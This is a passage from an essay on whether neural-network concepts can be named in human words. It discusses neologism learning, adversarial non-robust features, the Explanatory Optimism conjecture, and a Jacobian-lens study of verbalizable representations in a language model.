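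The low figure for guessing numbers makes sense because Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7. If it guessed only those two, it could find the right number only two times in nine.

The first two words teach the model something that English can already express. Only good_M conveys a concept from the model to people, and its effect is modest. Whatever the researchers understood of it came from describing responses in existing words. They read a response to a request for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe and described it as effusive, with rich language. The request for the opposite produced a refusal to give unsafe recipes, and the responses that Gemma scored lowest were often refusals.

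Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, at length, though they object that long descriptions are cumbersome. A person without the word "house" could still describe one, but couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but the claim in their paper's title is stronger. If every machine concept can be described at length in existing words, they all belong in the first row of the table at the start of this section.

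Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. They reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap, since "by definition, we do not yet know how to do what we can't". That doesn't follow, because a chess program can beat everyone by using familiar concepts and calculating much more. The chess study supports their reply better, because it tested specifically for novelty.

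Other critics would prefer a complete map of a network's circuits, or an exact account with no abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* but still do not understand how it works. They also ask what level of detail would be right, since nobody wants an explanation in terms of the atoms in the computer chip.

In a follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe the new words they had learned. One model described a word trained on incorrect answers in terms of answers that lack completeness or coherence. The researchers tested such descriptions by replacing the new word with its description in the prompt and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions that passed were "machine-only synonyms", which seemed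 to people to be unrelated to the concept. These are direct evidence for the earlier worry that a label can work between models without a person understanding it.

If any coined word counted as a name, every unit would be nameable. A researcher could call a neuron's pattern "glorp", define "glorp" as whatever the neuron fires on, and declare the neuron nameable. To rule this out, the definition could accept a coined word only if people who have studied some examples can predict the unit's activations on new ones. The grandmasters took a roughly similar test. But the definition would then depend on what people can learn, and the word itself would matter very little.

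### Patterns that people cannot see

The best candidates for concepts beyond human grasp come from image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature without mentioning people at all. For a task with two classes, written as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f of the image x, and it is useful if it correlates with the class:

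E[y · f(x)] > 0.

A feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst possible small change to the image. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" proposes that many useful features are not robust, and that adversarial examples work by altering these features.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph was changed very slightly until a trained classifier put it in a different class, then relabeled with that class. To a person, the results looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In the stricter version, every class moved to the next one in a fixed order, so a new classifier that learned from the visible objects would have given consistently wrong answers. A classifier trained only on these pictures still classified 43.7 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, where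 guessing would give 10 percent. It had learned from changes that people couldn't see, and what it learned helped it classify real photographs.

Other researchers soon published replies. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a classifier but from which a new one learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Wallace showed that a network can learn a surprising amount from another model's mistakes even when the images are unaltered, which suggests that the new classifier was partly copying the old one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that the non-robust features were largely useless to networks trained without class labels, so these features may depend more on the training method than on the images.

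Even if the original interpretation is right, it shows only that people can't see these patterns, not that they can't understand them. Physicists can describe ultraviolet light without seeing it. A mathematical description of a faint texture might also be possible, though a labeler looking at highlighted image patches wouldn't find it.

### The case for optimism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the opposite conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. It calls this conjecture Explanatory Optimism and argues that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. If the conjecture is true, the last row of the table should be empty for any network that has done more than memorise answers.

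The restriction to networks that generalise is sensible, because a network that handles new inputs must have learned some regularity, which a person could in principle state. A network that has memorised a thousand unrelated facts, by contrast, may have no explanation shorter than the facts themselves. The network that adds modulo 113 fits this well, since it first memorised its training pairs and only gradually built the method with circles. Modular multiplication fits too, since researchers found the explanation after it had seemed out of reach.

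But both are toy networks, and mathematicians had long understood the problems they solve. A regularity could also be much simpler than a list of answers and still be too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. A network that predicts protein structures or the weather might depend on thousands of interacting regularities, each easy to understand by itself. Whether people "understand" such an algorithm depends on how much they can rely on computers and still count as understanding it. The conjecture is hard to refute, like the version of the definition that requires only a possible label. It is more useful as a reason to keep looking than as support for the claim that every feature is nameable.

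### What a model can put into words

Another approach is to ask which representations the network itself connects to words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, whereas researchers usually find a direction first and then look for a word to label it.

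For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change to the activations h at one position in a text changes the final layer's activations, at that position and at every later one. They averaged the result over positions and a thousand passages:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying J_ℓ by W_U, the weights the model uses to turn its final activations into words, gives one direction per token. The averaging matters because, in a single passage, a direction might promote a word because of something peculiar to that context. A direction that promotes the word on average represents a general disposition to say it if the occasion arises. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of effects like J_ℓ.

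There are more tokens than dimensions, so adding up enough of these directions could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider only sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, and call the activations that such sums can produce the J-space. They found that the model relies heavily on these directions for some tasks and little for others. They did not discover that the directions can be named, because every direction in their set has a name by construction.

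In one experiment, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It never wrote the word "spider", but the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time. Replacing "France" with "China" could also change the model's answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent.

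One experiment tested how much the named part of a representation affects the model's answer. For each of 90 prompts, the direction for the unspoken concept was found by a method that doesn't use the lens, then split into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of cases, and in 6 percent when the remainder was also prevented from influencing the J-space in later layers. A label fitted to the whole direction would therefore mostly describe the part that has less effect on the answer.

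Other processing goes on without the J-space. In one test, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, its answer was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, its answer was Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet the model continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model can also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When someone asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

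The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a range of layers. With the heaviest suppression, the model still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. It failed almost completely at questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, and it became much worse at translation and writing sonnets. Its scores on one set of trivia questions also fell well below those of a smaller, unmodified model, so Anthropic oversimplifies when it says in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts.

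At any point, about 25 of the named directions are active, and they never account for more than about a tenth of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues report that low-level grammar and bookkeeping dominate the autoencoder latents outside the J-space, and people already have names for much of this. For example, the model uses the "number of characters in the current line" whether or not that quantity is in a form it can report. Researchers can therefore name a representation even when the model cannot verbalize it.

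At some positions, the lens finds words that make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether the words are noise, represent concepts without a one-token name, or reflect something real that the researchers fail to recognise. The lens can only list single tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is the animal, which is the body part and which is the answer.
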